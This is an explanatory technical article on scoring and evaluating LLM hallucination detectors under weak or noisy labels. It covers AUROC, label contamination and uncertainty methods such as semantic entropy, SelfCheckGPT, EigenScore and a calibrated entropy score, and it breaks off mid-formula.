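# Detecting hallucinated outputs from generative models with weak or noisy supervision

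## Hallucinations, detector scores and imperfect labels

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its output can be fluent but wrong, which researchers call a hallucination. They have built many detectors, which score each output by how likely it is to be a hallucination. To build or test a detector, they need outputs that someone has checked. These are scarce, so developers often rely on weak supervision: labels written by another model, outputs they presume to be correct, or large collections that nobody has checked. These substitutes contain mistakes, which can damage both the detector and the measurement of its performance.

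### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination broadly, as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. This definition covers both outputs that are false about the world and outputs that go beyond what a given source text supports, although the two need different checks.

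Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July (reported in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article on the test). This answer is a falsehood about the world, and anyone can check it without knowing what documents the chatbot was given.

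A claim can also lack support when its reference is correct. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, includes an example about a question set called SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the cited work exists and the reference is correct, but part of the content attributed to it is made up. Web search reduces reference errors proportionally more than unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, and claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

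The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. When a user asks for an answer based on a document, a true statement that the document doesn't contain is a hallucination in the sense of lacking support, but an accurate restatement of an error in the document is not. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the support sense and distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. An output is faithful if it is not a hallucination under the definition in use, so you need to know the definition to interpret a detector's results.

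Current leading models still hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test launched in October 2026 by a company that benchmarks AI models, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with refusals counting as zero. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate near 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a published hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right answers and only 5% wrong ones. The questions are harder than everyday ones because the company removed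 those that models already answered reliably. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so even these results depend on automatic labels.

A hallucination rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the denominator. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent software packages. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) and the lowest per generated response (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Most research on detectors uses the whole response as the unit. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged single sentences, but an answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence in it was unsupported.

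### What a detector can observe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a question Q and an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

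P(answer | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, a₁, a₂) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 thus has probability 0.36. A longer answer has more factors below 1, so many detectors average over tokens instead of using the raw product.

The model computes the distribution in its last step. Before that, a stack of layers turns each token into hidden states, one per layer, each a vector of typically several thousand numbers. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, write the last step as softmax(W·f + b), where f is the hidden state at the last layer, W and b are fixed parameters of the model, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. The probabilities can therefore always be recomputed from the hidden states and the model's parameters, but the hidden states can't always be recovered from the probabilities. Earlier layers may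 also carry information that never appears in the distribution.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only text. They may ask the model how confident it is, or draw several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. Gray-box detectors also use probabilities, either those of the tokens in the answer or, in one method, the probability the model assigns to "False" when asked whether its own answer is true. White-box detectors use hidden states or other internal quantities. One example is a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays fixed.

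A company that sells a model over the internet may return only text, or text with some probabilities, but anyone can run an open-weight model and record everything it computes. Li and colleagues ran their own experiments on open-weight Llama and Qwen models, mostly of 3 to 14 billion parameters. So the evidence about white-box detectors comes from much smaller models than those at the top of the AA-Omniscience table.

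### Score, threshold and test labels

A hallucination detector gives each output a score, with higher scores meaning that a hallucination is more likely. Acting on the score requires a threshold, above which the system flags the output for a warning, a refusal or a human check. Testing whether the scores and threshold work requires labeled outputs. Scoring, choosing a threshold and testing are separate problems, and a system can have a good solution to one and a bad solution to another.

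Papers differ in which outputs get high detector scores and in how they label test answers. Du and colleagues' classifier gives high scores to truthful outputs, while Li and colleagues give high scores to hallucinations. Du and colleagues count an answer as truthful when it scores above 0.5 against a reference answer on BLEURT, a trained measure of textual similarity. Li and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini compare each response with the reference and mark it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and they then drop the abstentions. Both procedures are inexpensive and repeatable, and neither involves a person reading each answer.

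At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of faithful outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never decreases either rate. A detector that flags every output catches every hallucination, but it is useless because it also flags every faithful output.

### AUROC, a measure of order

Each threshold gives its own pair of true and false positive rates, so researchers usually compare detectors with a number that does not depend on the threshold. One such number is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful output, with a tie counting as half. A value of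 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Here are seven invented outputs, with their scores and the squares of those scores.

| Output | Status | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hallucination | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | faithful | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| C | hallucination | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | hallucination | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| E | faithful | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| F | faithful | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| G | faithful | 0.1 | 0.01 |

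Pairing each of the three hallucinations with each of the four faithful outputs gives twelve pairs. A scores above all four faithful outputs. C and D each score above E, F and G but below B. Ten of the twelve pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C on the original scores, for a true positive rate of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/4. On the squared scores, it flags only A, and the rates drop to 1/3 and 0. AUROC is still 10/12, or about 0.83, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and squaring positive numbers does not change their order. The same holds for any strictly increasing function. Halving all the scores, for example, would also leave AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing.

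A high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of hallucination, and it does not determine where to put the threshold. Choosing a threshold requires calibration data, which is a sample of outputs used to learn what scores are typical. Undetected hallucinations in that sample can distort the choice.

AUROC can also fall below 0.5, when a detector tends to rate truthful outputs as more likely to be hallucinated than hallucinated ones. In Du and colleagues' comparison, EigenScore, a method that compares hidden states across repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.42 with the model OPT-6.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Reversing the sign of EigenScore would have given 0.58, but knowing to reverse it requires labels. Most of the AUROC values that Li and colleagues report for their 16 detectors on four open-weight models lie between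 0.5 and 0.8.

### Why clean labels are expensive

Checking an output can take careful investigation. In a Full Fact test on 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 migrant arrivals by small boat in the first half of 2026. The fact-checkers traced the figure to the subtraction of July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. The arithmetic was right, but the total ran to 1 August, so the figure for January to June wrongly included that day's arrivals.

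Chen and colleagues document the work of labelling a whole dataset, TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. The texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Eighteen annotators went through two rounds of training, after which a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. In the first stage, two people therefore labelled each sample, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The team then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of disagreements, dropped the weakest annotators, and had three people label each remaining sample. Even "clean" labels are in practice majority votes among people who make mistakes. Du and colleagues point out that annotation also has to start again when new models produce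 new kinds of output.

Developers have tried to avoid the work of labeling by asking models to write wrong answers, such as those GPT-3.5 produced for the dataset HaluEval. But requested errors are easier to detect than natural ones. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B as a detector, it classified 99.6% of HaluEval's test answers correctly, but only 72.7% of those in TRIVIA+. Labeling every TRIVIA+ test answer as faithful would have been correct 65% of the time.

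Another way to reduce human labeling is to use an LLM judge, a language model that labels the outputs of other models. On TRIVIA+, the judge that Chen and colleagues used matched the human label 74.9% of the time.

### Kinds of supervision and the contamination mixture

One formula describes most of what developers have to work with. Du and colleagues write the distribution of unlabelled outputs as

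P = (1 − π)P_true + πP_hal

where P_true is the distribution of faithful outputs, P_hal is the distribution of hallucinations, and π is the share of hallucinations in the mixture. One can picture each output as the result of a weighted coin toss: with probability π it comes from P_hal, otherwise from P_true, and nobody records how the coin fell. If π is 0.2, a thousand outputs contain about 200 hallucinations in unknown places. Statisticians know this as Huber's contamination model. The formula alone does not determine π, because without further assumptions one can divide the same mixture into two parts in many ways.

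With clean labels, a developer has one sample of faithful outputs (π = 0) and one of hallucinations (π = 1), and can train an ordinary classifier. Label noise mixes the two. In Chen and colleagues' results on TRIVIA+, about 35 of every 100 outputs are hallucinations. Their judge correctly flags 29 of these and wrongly flags 19 of the 65 faithful outputs. A detector trained on the judge's labels would therefore learn "hallucination" from a set with a π of about 0.60 and "faithful" from a set with a π of about 0.12. Such errors tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of output, and models of label noise differ in how they treat this.

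Some methods learn what normal outputs look like from a reference set of faithful examples only, then score new outputs by how far they depart from that norm. These methods assume that the reference set contains no hallucinations (π = 0), which is false if the set came from a judge or an unchecked log. Other methods start from the unlabelled mixture and try to separate the hallucinated outputs from the faithful ones, relying on some regularity such as hallucinations being the minority or lying further from the average hidden state.

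The remaining approach combines a few labels with many unlabelled outputs. A small checked sample can show whether a detector's score tends to rise or fall with hallucination, help to choose settings and give a rough estimate of π. If 22 of 100 checked outputs are hallucinations, π is probably between 0.14 and 0.30. In practice, some methods that train on unlabelled outputs also use a few labels to choose settings. HaloScope trains this way, but Du and colleagues chose its layer and other settings on a separate validation set of 100 questions.

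Benchmarks are a poor guide to π in ordinary use. Hallucinations make up 29% of the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved web texts, and half of HaluEval by construction. Their share in TRIVIA+ is high partly because Chen and colleagues selected questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference. AUROC and the true and false positive rates do not depend on π, since they treat hallucinations and faithful outputs separately. However, the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations does depend on it. At a threshold with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, that share is about 81% when π = 0.35 and 30% when π = 0.05.

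## Uncertainty scores from token probabilities and repeated answers

Some detectors need no labelled outputs to compute a score because they treat the model's uncertainty as a sign of possible hallucination. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge should spread its probability over many continuations, or give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) illustrate this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has seen many texts about Messi is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally plausible, so the distribution is flat and the word the model samples is likely to be wrong.

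The link between uncertainty and hallucination is stronger on some tasks than on others. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) computed 46 uncertainty scores for answers from three open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that the link was often weak. The best-known scores date from 2020 to 2024, and current studies still use them as baselines.

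### Scores from a single answer

The simplest score is the probability of the answer itself. Researchers usually take its negative logarithm, which turns the product over tokens into a sum:

−log P(answer | Q) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the T tokens of the answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The score is 0 when every token had probability 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.693, or about 1.02. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores 2.11, which is higher only because the answer is longer.

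Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

For the three-token answer, the mean negative log probability is about 0.34 and the perplexity is exp(0.34), or about 1.41. A model that picked each token from 1.41 equally likely options would have the same perplexity. The twenty-token answer has a perplexity of 1.11, so the ranking of the two answers is now reversed. Papers often call the mean negative log probability itself "perplexity", as Agnimo and colleagues do, and as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *INSIDE*. The two versions have the same AUROC but need different thresholds.

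An average can also hide a single low-probability token. Suppose a sentence has nineteen tokens with probability 0.95 and one, the surname of the wrong person, with probability 0.1. Its mean negative log probability is 0.16, less than half that of the three-token answer. Manakul and colleagues therefore also use the highest negative log probability of any token as a score, which is 2.30 for this sentence and 0.69 for the three-token answer.

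Sequence probability and perplexity use only the tokens that the model chose. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and mean token entropy is the average of H_t over the answer. If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty alternatives have probability 0.01 each instead, the entropy is 2.65, although the chosen token contributes the same amount to perplexity in both cases.

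For GPT-3, Manakul and colleagues computed entropy from only the five most probable tokens at each step. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compare token entropies with those of a reference set. They note that entropy over k tokens cannot exceed log k. With five tokens the maximum is 1.61, so the GPT-3 values are not comparable with entropies over a full vocabulary.

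Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Agnimo and colleagues use a prompt that gives the question and the proposed answer, then ends with "Is the proposed answer True or False?" The score is −log P("True"), where P("True") is the probability that the model replies "True". A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.22, and 0.3 gives 1.20. Li and colleagues use the probability of "False" instead, which ranks answers in the same order if the two probabilities add up to 1. A longer version of the prompt first lists several other answers that the model has produced, then asks about one of them. When a service returns no probabilities, a developer can ask the true-or-false question ten times and count how often the model replies "True".

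Stated confidence requires even less access to the model. The developer asks the model for its confidence in an answer as a number, such as 80%, and uses one minus that number as the detector score. This score helps only if the model tends to state higher confidence when its answers are correct. If it states 90% for nearly every answer, the scores are almost useless for ranking them.

Answer length in tokens can predict hallucinations, even though it hardly measures uncertainty, because longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. Agnimo and colleagues measured this effect on RAGTruth, where human annotators marked unsupported passages. Among answers from Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among answers of similar length, token count was barely better than chance, with mean AUROC values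 of 0.54 to 0.57. A score that grows with length, such as the negative log probability of the whole sequence, can therefore look good on such data while detecting little besides length.

### Averaging over several answers

To get different answers to the same question, a developer has the model draw each token at random from its distribution. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature τ, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at temperature 1, their probabilities at temperature 0.5 are about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02.

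Length-normalised entropy is the simplest score from repeated answers. The developer draws S answers, computes the mean negative log probability of each, and averages the results:

U = −(1/S) Σ_s (1/T_s) log P(answer_s | Q)

T_s is the number of tokens in answer s. Three answers with means of 0.34, 0.11 and 0.60 give a score of 0.35. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed the measure in 2020 for a group of models, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) applied it to a single model in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They point out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests with open-weight OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, the division made a large difference on CoQA, where the answers to questions about supplied passages vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where most reference answers are single words or short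 phrases.

### Checking an answer against others

Unlike length-normalised entropy, SelfCheckGPT compares the model's answers with one another, and it needs only their text. Manakul and colleagues have the model write a main answer at temperature 0, then 20 more at temperature 1. They check each sentence of the main answer against each of the 20 and average the results to score that sentence. The other answers should tend to repeat a fact the model has learned and to differ where it has hallucinated one.

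The method has five versions, which differ in how they check a sentence. In the prompt version, a language model says whether the other answer supports the sentence, and "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 14 answers support a sentence, 5 do not and 1 reply is unusable, the score is (5 + 0.5)/20, or 0.275. Another version uses a natural language inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the average over the 20 answers of

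P(contradiction) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

This formula leaves out the neutral class, which matters when another answer does not mention the fact. If the classifier gives 0.96 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.01 to entailment, the result is 0.75, close to the score for a clear contradiction.

The other three versions are more indirect. One uses BERTScore, a trained similarity measure, to find the most similar sentence in each of the other answers, then subtracts the average similarity from 1. Another turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and tests whether the other answers lead to the same choices. The last fits a simple word-frequency model to all the answers and gives high scores to sentences whose words are rare in those answers.

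Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written about people and other topics. Each passage had about eight sentences, so the prompt version took about 160 checks per passage, in addition to generating the 20 extra passages. It also needed a capable model, because a smaller version of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA could not do the checking reliably.

### Semantic entropy

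A model can look more uncertain than it is when it words the same answer in different ways. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, so the probabilities of the two meanings are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meanings, which Kuhn and colleagues call semantic entropy, is 0.33.

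The calculation has three steps, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. First, the model answers the question several times; they used ten answers at temperature 1. Second, an algorithm sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, and the entailment model sees the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches. Third, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales the totals so that they add up to 1, and computes

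SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of cluster c. Farquhar and colleagues also have a count-based version, in which P(c) is simply the share of answers in the cluster. Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1:

SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It would be 0 for ten answers with the same meaning and log 10, or 2.30, for ten answers with different meanings.

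The count-based version needs only text, so Farquhar and colleagues could use it on GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time. But its scores are coarse. Ten answers can split into clusters in only 42 different size patterns, and five answers in only seven, so many questions get the same score. Implementations also use different formulas, so a threshold from one may be wrong for another. For example, Kuhn and colleagues' original estimate averages −log P(c) over the clusters without weighting them by probability, which gives 1.34 instead of 0.90 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

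Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT and found more clusters, on average, for questions that the model got wrong. On TriviaQA, the average was 3.89 clusters for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was above 0.3.

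Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, which all its answers share. In the example with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, an answer from the largest cluster and the lone answer in the smallest both get 0.90, although the lone answer looks more doubtful. Length-normalised entropy has the same limitation. SelfCheckGPT does not, because it scores one main answer by comparing the others with it.

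Long texts need extra steps, since two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others, or cover the same facts in a different order. For biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues first had a model split the text into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. They computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it across the claim's questions. A single paragraph can therefore require dozens of model calls. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids the need for repeated answers at test time.

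### Degrees of similarity: kernel language entropy and EigenScore

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either equivalent or completely different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that "apple" is then as far from "granny smith" as from "house". Their method replaces the clusters with degrees of similarity:

1. The model answers the question N times.
2. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Its probabilities determine a weight W_ij, which is high when answers i and j are close in meaning. The answers now form a network with weighted links.
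3. The method computes the matrix L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each answer's total weight, and then K = exp(−tL). K describes how far heat would spread through the network in time t: a lot between strongly linked answers, and not at all between unconnected ones.
4. After rescaling K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the score is −Σ λ log λ over its eigenvalues λ. This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixed quantum states.

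For two answers with t = 1, the score is 0.69 when the link between them has weight 0 (both eigenvalues are 0.5), 0.58 when the weight is 0.5, and 0.37 when it is 1. The count-based semantic entropy of two answers can only be 0.69 or 0. The score also depends heavily on t. At t = 0.3, the value in Agnimo and colleagues' experiments, a link of weight 1 lowers the score only to 0.65. At very large t, almost any connected network scores close to 0, so the score no longer separates close agreement from loose agreement.

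EigenScore measures similarity inside the model, with no entailment model. Chen, Liu and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 0.5 and take one hidden state from each, that of the last token at the middle layer. They subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then compute the inner product of every pair of vectors. This gives a ten-by-ten matrix Σ. They add a small constant, 0.001, to its diagonal, and the score is the average logarithm of the resulting eigenvalues:

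EigenScore = (1/K) Σ_i log λ_i

where K is the number of answers. If the hidden states are nearly the same, most eigenvalues are close to 0, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. For two centred vectors of length 1, an inner product of 0 gives a score of about 0, while an inner product of 0.99 gives about −1.9. The constant keeps the score finite when two answers are identical, in which case it is about −3.1.

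### Cost and access

The table lists what each score needs beyond the answer itself. The numbers of extra answers come from the original papers where those papers state them, but the figure of ten for length-normalised entropy and kernel language entropy is an assumption.

| Score | Access to the model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | probabilities of the chosen tokens | none |
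| Mean token entropy | full next-token distributions | none |
| Self-evaluation | probability of "True", or text if repeated | one short call, or about ten |
| Stated confidence | text | at most one short call |
| Answer length | text | none |
| Length-normalised entropy | probabilities of the chosen tokens | ten answers |
| SelfCheckGPT | text | 20 answers, and 20 checks per sentence |
| Semantic entropy | token probabilities, or text if count-based | ten answers, and up to 90 entailment checks |
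| Kernel language entropy | text | ten answers, and 90 entailment checks |
| EigenScore | hidden states | ten answers |

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions gives the 90 checks. Semantic entropy usually needs fewer, because the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster. The entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues used has 1.5 billion parameters, so its checks take little compute compared with generating the answers with a much larger model. Li and colleagues measured running time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and found that detectors that need repeated answers take far longer than those that reuse a single answer.

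Some answers, such as those in a published dataset, come without token probabilities. If the model that generated them has open weights, a developer can feed it the question and the finished answer and read off the probability of each token, as Agnimo and colleagues did for RAGTruth. For a closed model, Manakul and colleagues tried using LLaMA as a substitute to compute probabilities for text generated by GPT-3. These probabilities measure how likely the text is under LLaMA, which may have learned different facts than GPT-3.

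### Confidently wrong, or uncertain only about wording

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C in one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D in the next. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

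Ten identical wrong answers form a single cluster, so their semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. A threshold low enough to flag them would flag every other answer too, and drawing more answers does not help if the model keeps repeating the mistake. SelfCheckGPT detects no disagreement among the answers, EigenScore is low because their hidden states are nearly identical, and perplexity is low if the model gives each wrong token a high probability. Self-evaluation and stated confidence rely on the same model that made the mistake.

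Two of the methods from before 2025 try to reduce this false agreement. *SAC3* (2023) rephrases the question and also puts it to a second model. In one of its examples, the second model contradicts the original answer and gives the correct one, that 3691 is prime. The second model helps only if it does not share the error, and using it adds more calls. Chen, Liu and colleagues instead cap extreme values in the hidden states near the model's output layer as it writes the answers, on the theory that these values make it overconfident. They set the limits for each coordinate from 3,000 recent tokens, so that only the highest and lowest 0.2% of values change.

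Uncertainty scores can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging answers that agree in meaning because their wording differs. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. All its answers named the industrial sector, but in different sentences, so entropy over token sequences wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation. Semantic entropy avoided this error, but it wrongly signalled uncertainty when the same model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the other way round, so the algorithm put the answers in separate clusters.

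Even perfect clustering would not remove all false alarms, because a question such as "Name a European capital" has many correct answers, and a model that knows them all may give a different one each time. Kernel language entropy reduces the problem when the correct answers are close in meaning. In an example from Nikitin and colleagues, a model that alternates between the mathematicians Kolmogorov and Laplace, both good answers to the question, gets a lower uncertainty score than a model whose answers have nothing in common.

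### Where labels still enter

All of these scores can be computed without labels, but choosing a threshold with known error rates still requires outputs that have been checked for hallucinations. A perplexity of 1.41, a semantic entropy of 0.90 and an EigenScore of −1.9 are on different scales, and none of these scales has a natural cut-off between faithful outputs and hallucinations.

The sampling temperature is another such choice. If it is too low, the answers hardly differ even when the model's uncertainty is high, and if it is too high, they differ even on questions the model can answer correctly. Kuhn and colleagues tried several temperatures and got the highest AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5, but they had to know which answers were correct to find this. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. A developer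 with a new model or task can't tell from these results alone which temperature will work.

The clustering model relies on a different kind of human label, because entailment classifiers are trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled. Kuhn and colleagues also checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled generations, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for clustering because it agreed well with human raters and led to good detection. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces the entailment model with embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. Raising this threshold separates more answers, which tends to increase the entropy, while lowering it merges more of them, including some that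 contradict each other.

Other settings raise the same issue. Nikitin and colleagues choose t either by performance on labelled validation data or, without labels, by plotting how quickly the entropy collapses as they add links to an artificial network. EigenScore requires choosing a layer. Self-evaluation can use labels directly in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues include up to 20 worked examples, each marked with whether the proposed answer was true.

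## Testing token entropies against a reference set

A mean token entropy of 0.5 may be high for one model and ordinary for another. A developer can judge whether it is unusual by comparing it with the entropies of answers presumed to be faithful. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani and colleagues introduced in May 2026, makes this comparison using a single answer and its next-token probabilities. Once the reference set exists, computing CES takes about as much computation as computing perplexity.

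Villani and colleagues also tested CES with hallucinations in the reference set. It ranked answers almost exactly as well when half the set was contaminated as when it was clean. The ranking is stable largely because of the formula, but the score values are not stable.

### From a pool of entropies to a score

A person or an LLM judge first picks out the faithful answers in the calibration data, and a program puts the entropies of all their tokens into one pool. For any entropy z, F(z) is the share of tokens in the pool with an entropy of z or less. For a new answer, the method takes the mean of the token entropies, h̄, and the highest of them, h_max, looks up both in F, and combines the results:

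CES = √(F(h̄) × F(h_max))

A hypothetical five-token answer has entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.6, so the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.5. If 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.5, and 95% have one of at most 1.5, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82.

Suppose some hallucinated answers end up in the reference set. Their tokens tend to have higher entropies, so smaller shares of the pool lie below 0.5 and 1.5. If those shares fall to 0.67 and 0.92, the same answer's score drops to about 0.79.

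The formula includes the maximum because an average can hide a single uncertain token. However, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lowest Span Confidence* that a score taken from the least confident token also reacts to rare but correct words.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) had already combined a mean with a maximum in its method, WEPR. WEPR splits each token's entropy into the contributions of the most probable candidate, the second most probable and so on. It then learns weights for the means and maxima of these contributions by logistic regression, according to Artefact's company blog post *Detecting hallucinations in LLMs one token at a time*. WEPR therefore needs labelled examples of hallucinations, while CES needs only faithful answers. An unsupervised version of CES uses no labels and pools the tokens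 of every answer in the calibration data.

### What the guarantees assume

With a finite reference set, F is only an estimate of F₀, the true distribution of token entropies in faithful answers. Villani and colleagues prove a bound on the largest gap between the two when the set contains L faithful answers:

P(largest gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Lε²)

This bound extends the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about estimated distributions, to answers of random length. To be 95% sure that the gap is below 0.1, a developer needs 185 faithful answers, or 738 for a gap below 0.05. These numbers are conservative because the bound treats each answer as a single token. A sharper version replaces L with the total number of tokens. For 365 answers of ten tokens each, it lowers the guaranteed gap from 0.071 to 0.022.

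Both versions assume that the token entropies of a faithful answer are independent draws from F₀. Under this assumption, a high entropy at one token does not make a high entropy at the next more likely, and easy and hard questions produce the same distribution of entropies. To test independence, Villani and colleagues computed the correlation between the entropies of neighbouring tokens in 18,705 answers. The median correlation was 0.061, and 80.5% of the answers fell within the range expected from independent draws.

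That is weaker support for the assumption than it seems. If all the answers met the assumption, about 95% would fall within the range. The range is wide for short answers, at ±0.65 for nine tokens, so many dependent sequences would also fall within it. The correlation between neighbours is measured around each answer's own average, so it does not show whether average entropy differs between answers.

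Another theorem covers the errors of the detector. Suppose that hallucinated answers have a higher mean entropy than faithful ones and can reach a higher maximum. Then both the false positive rate and the share of missed hallucinations fall exponentially as answers get longer. The bound on the false positive rate is

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²)

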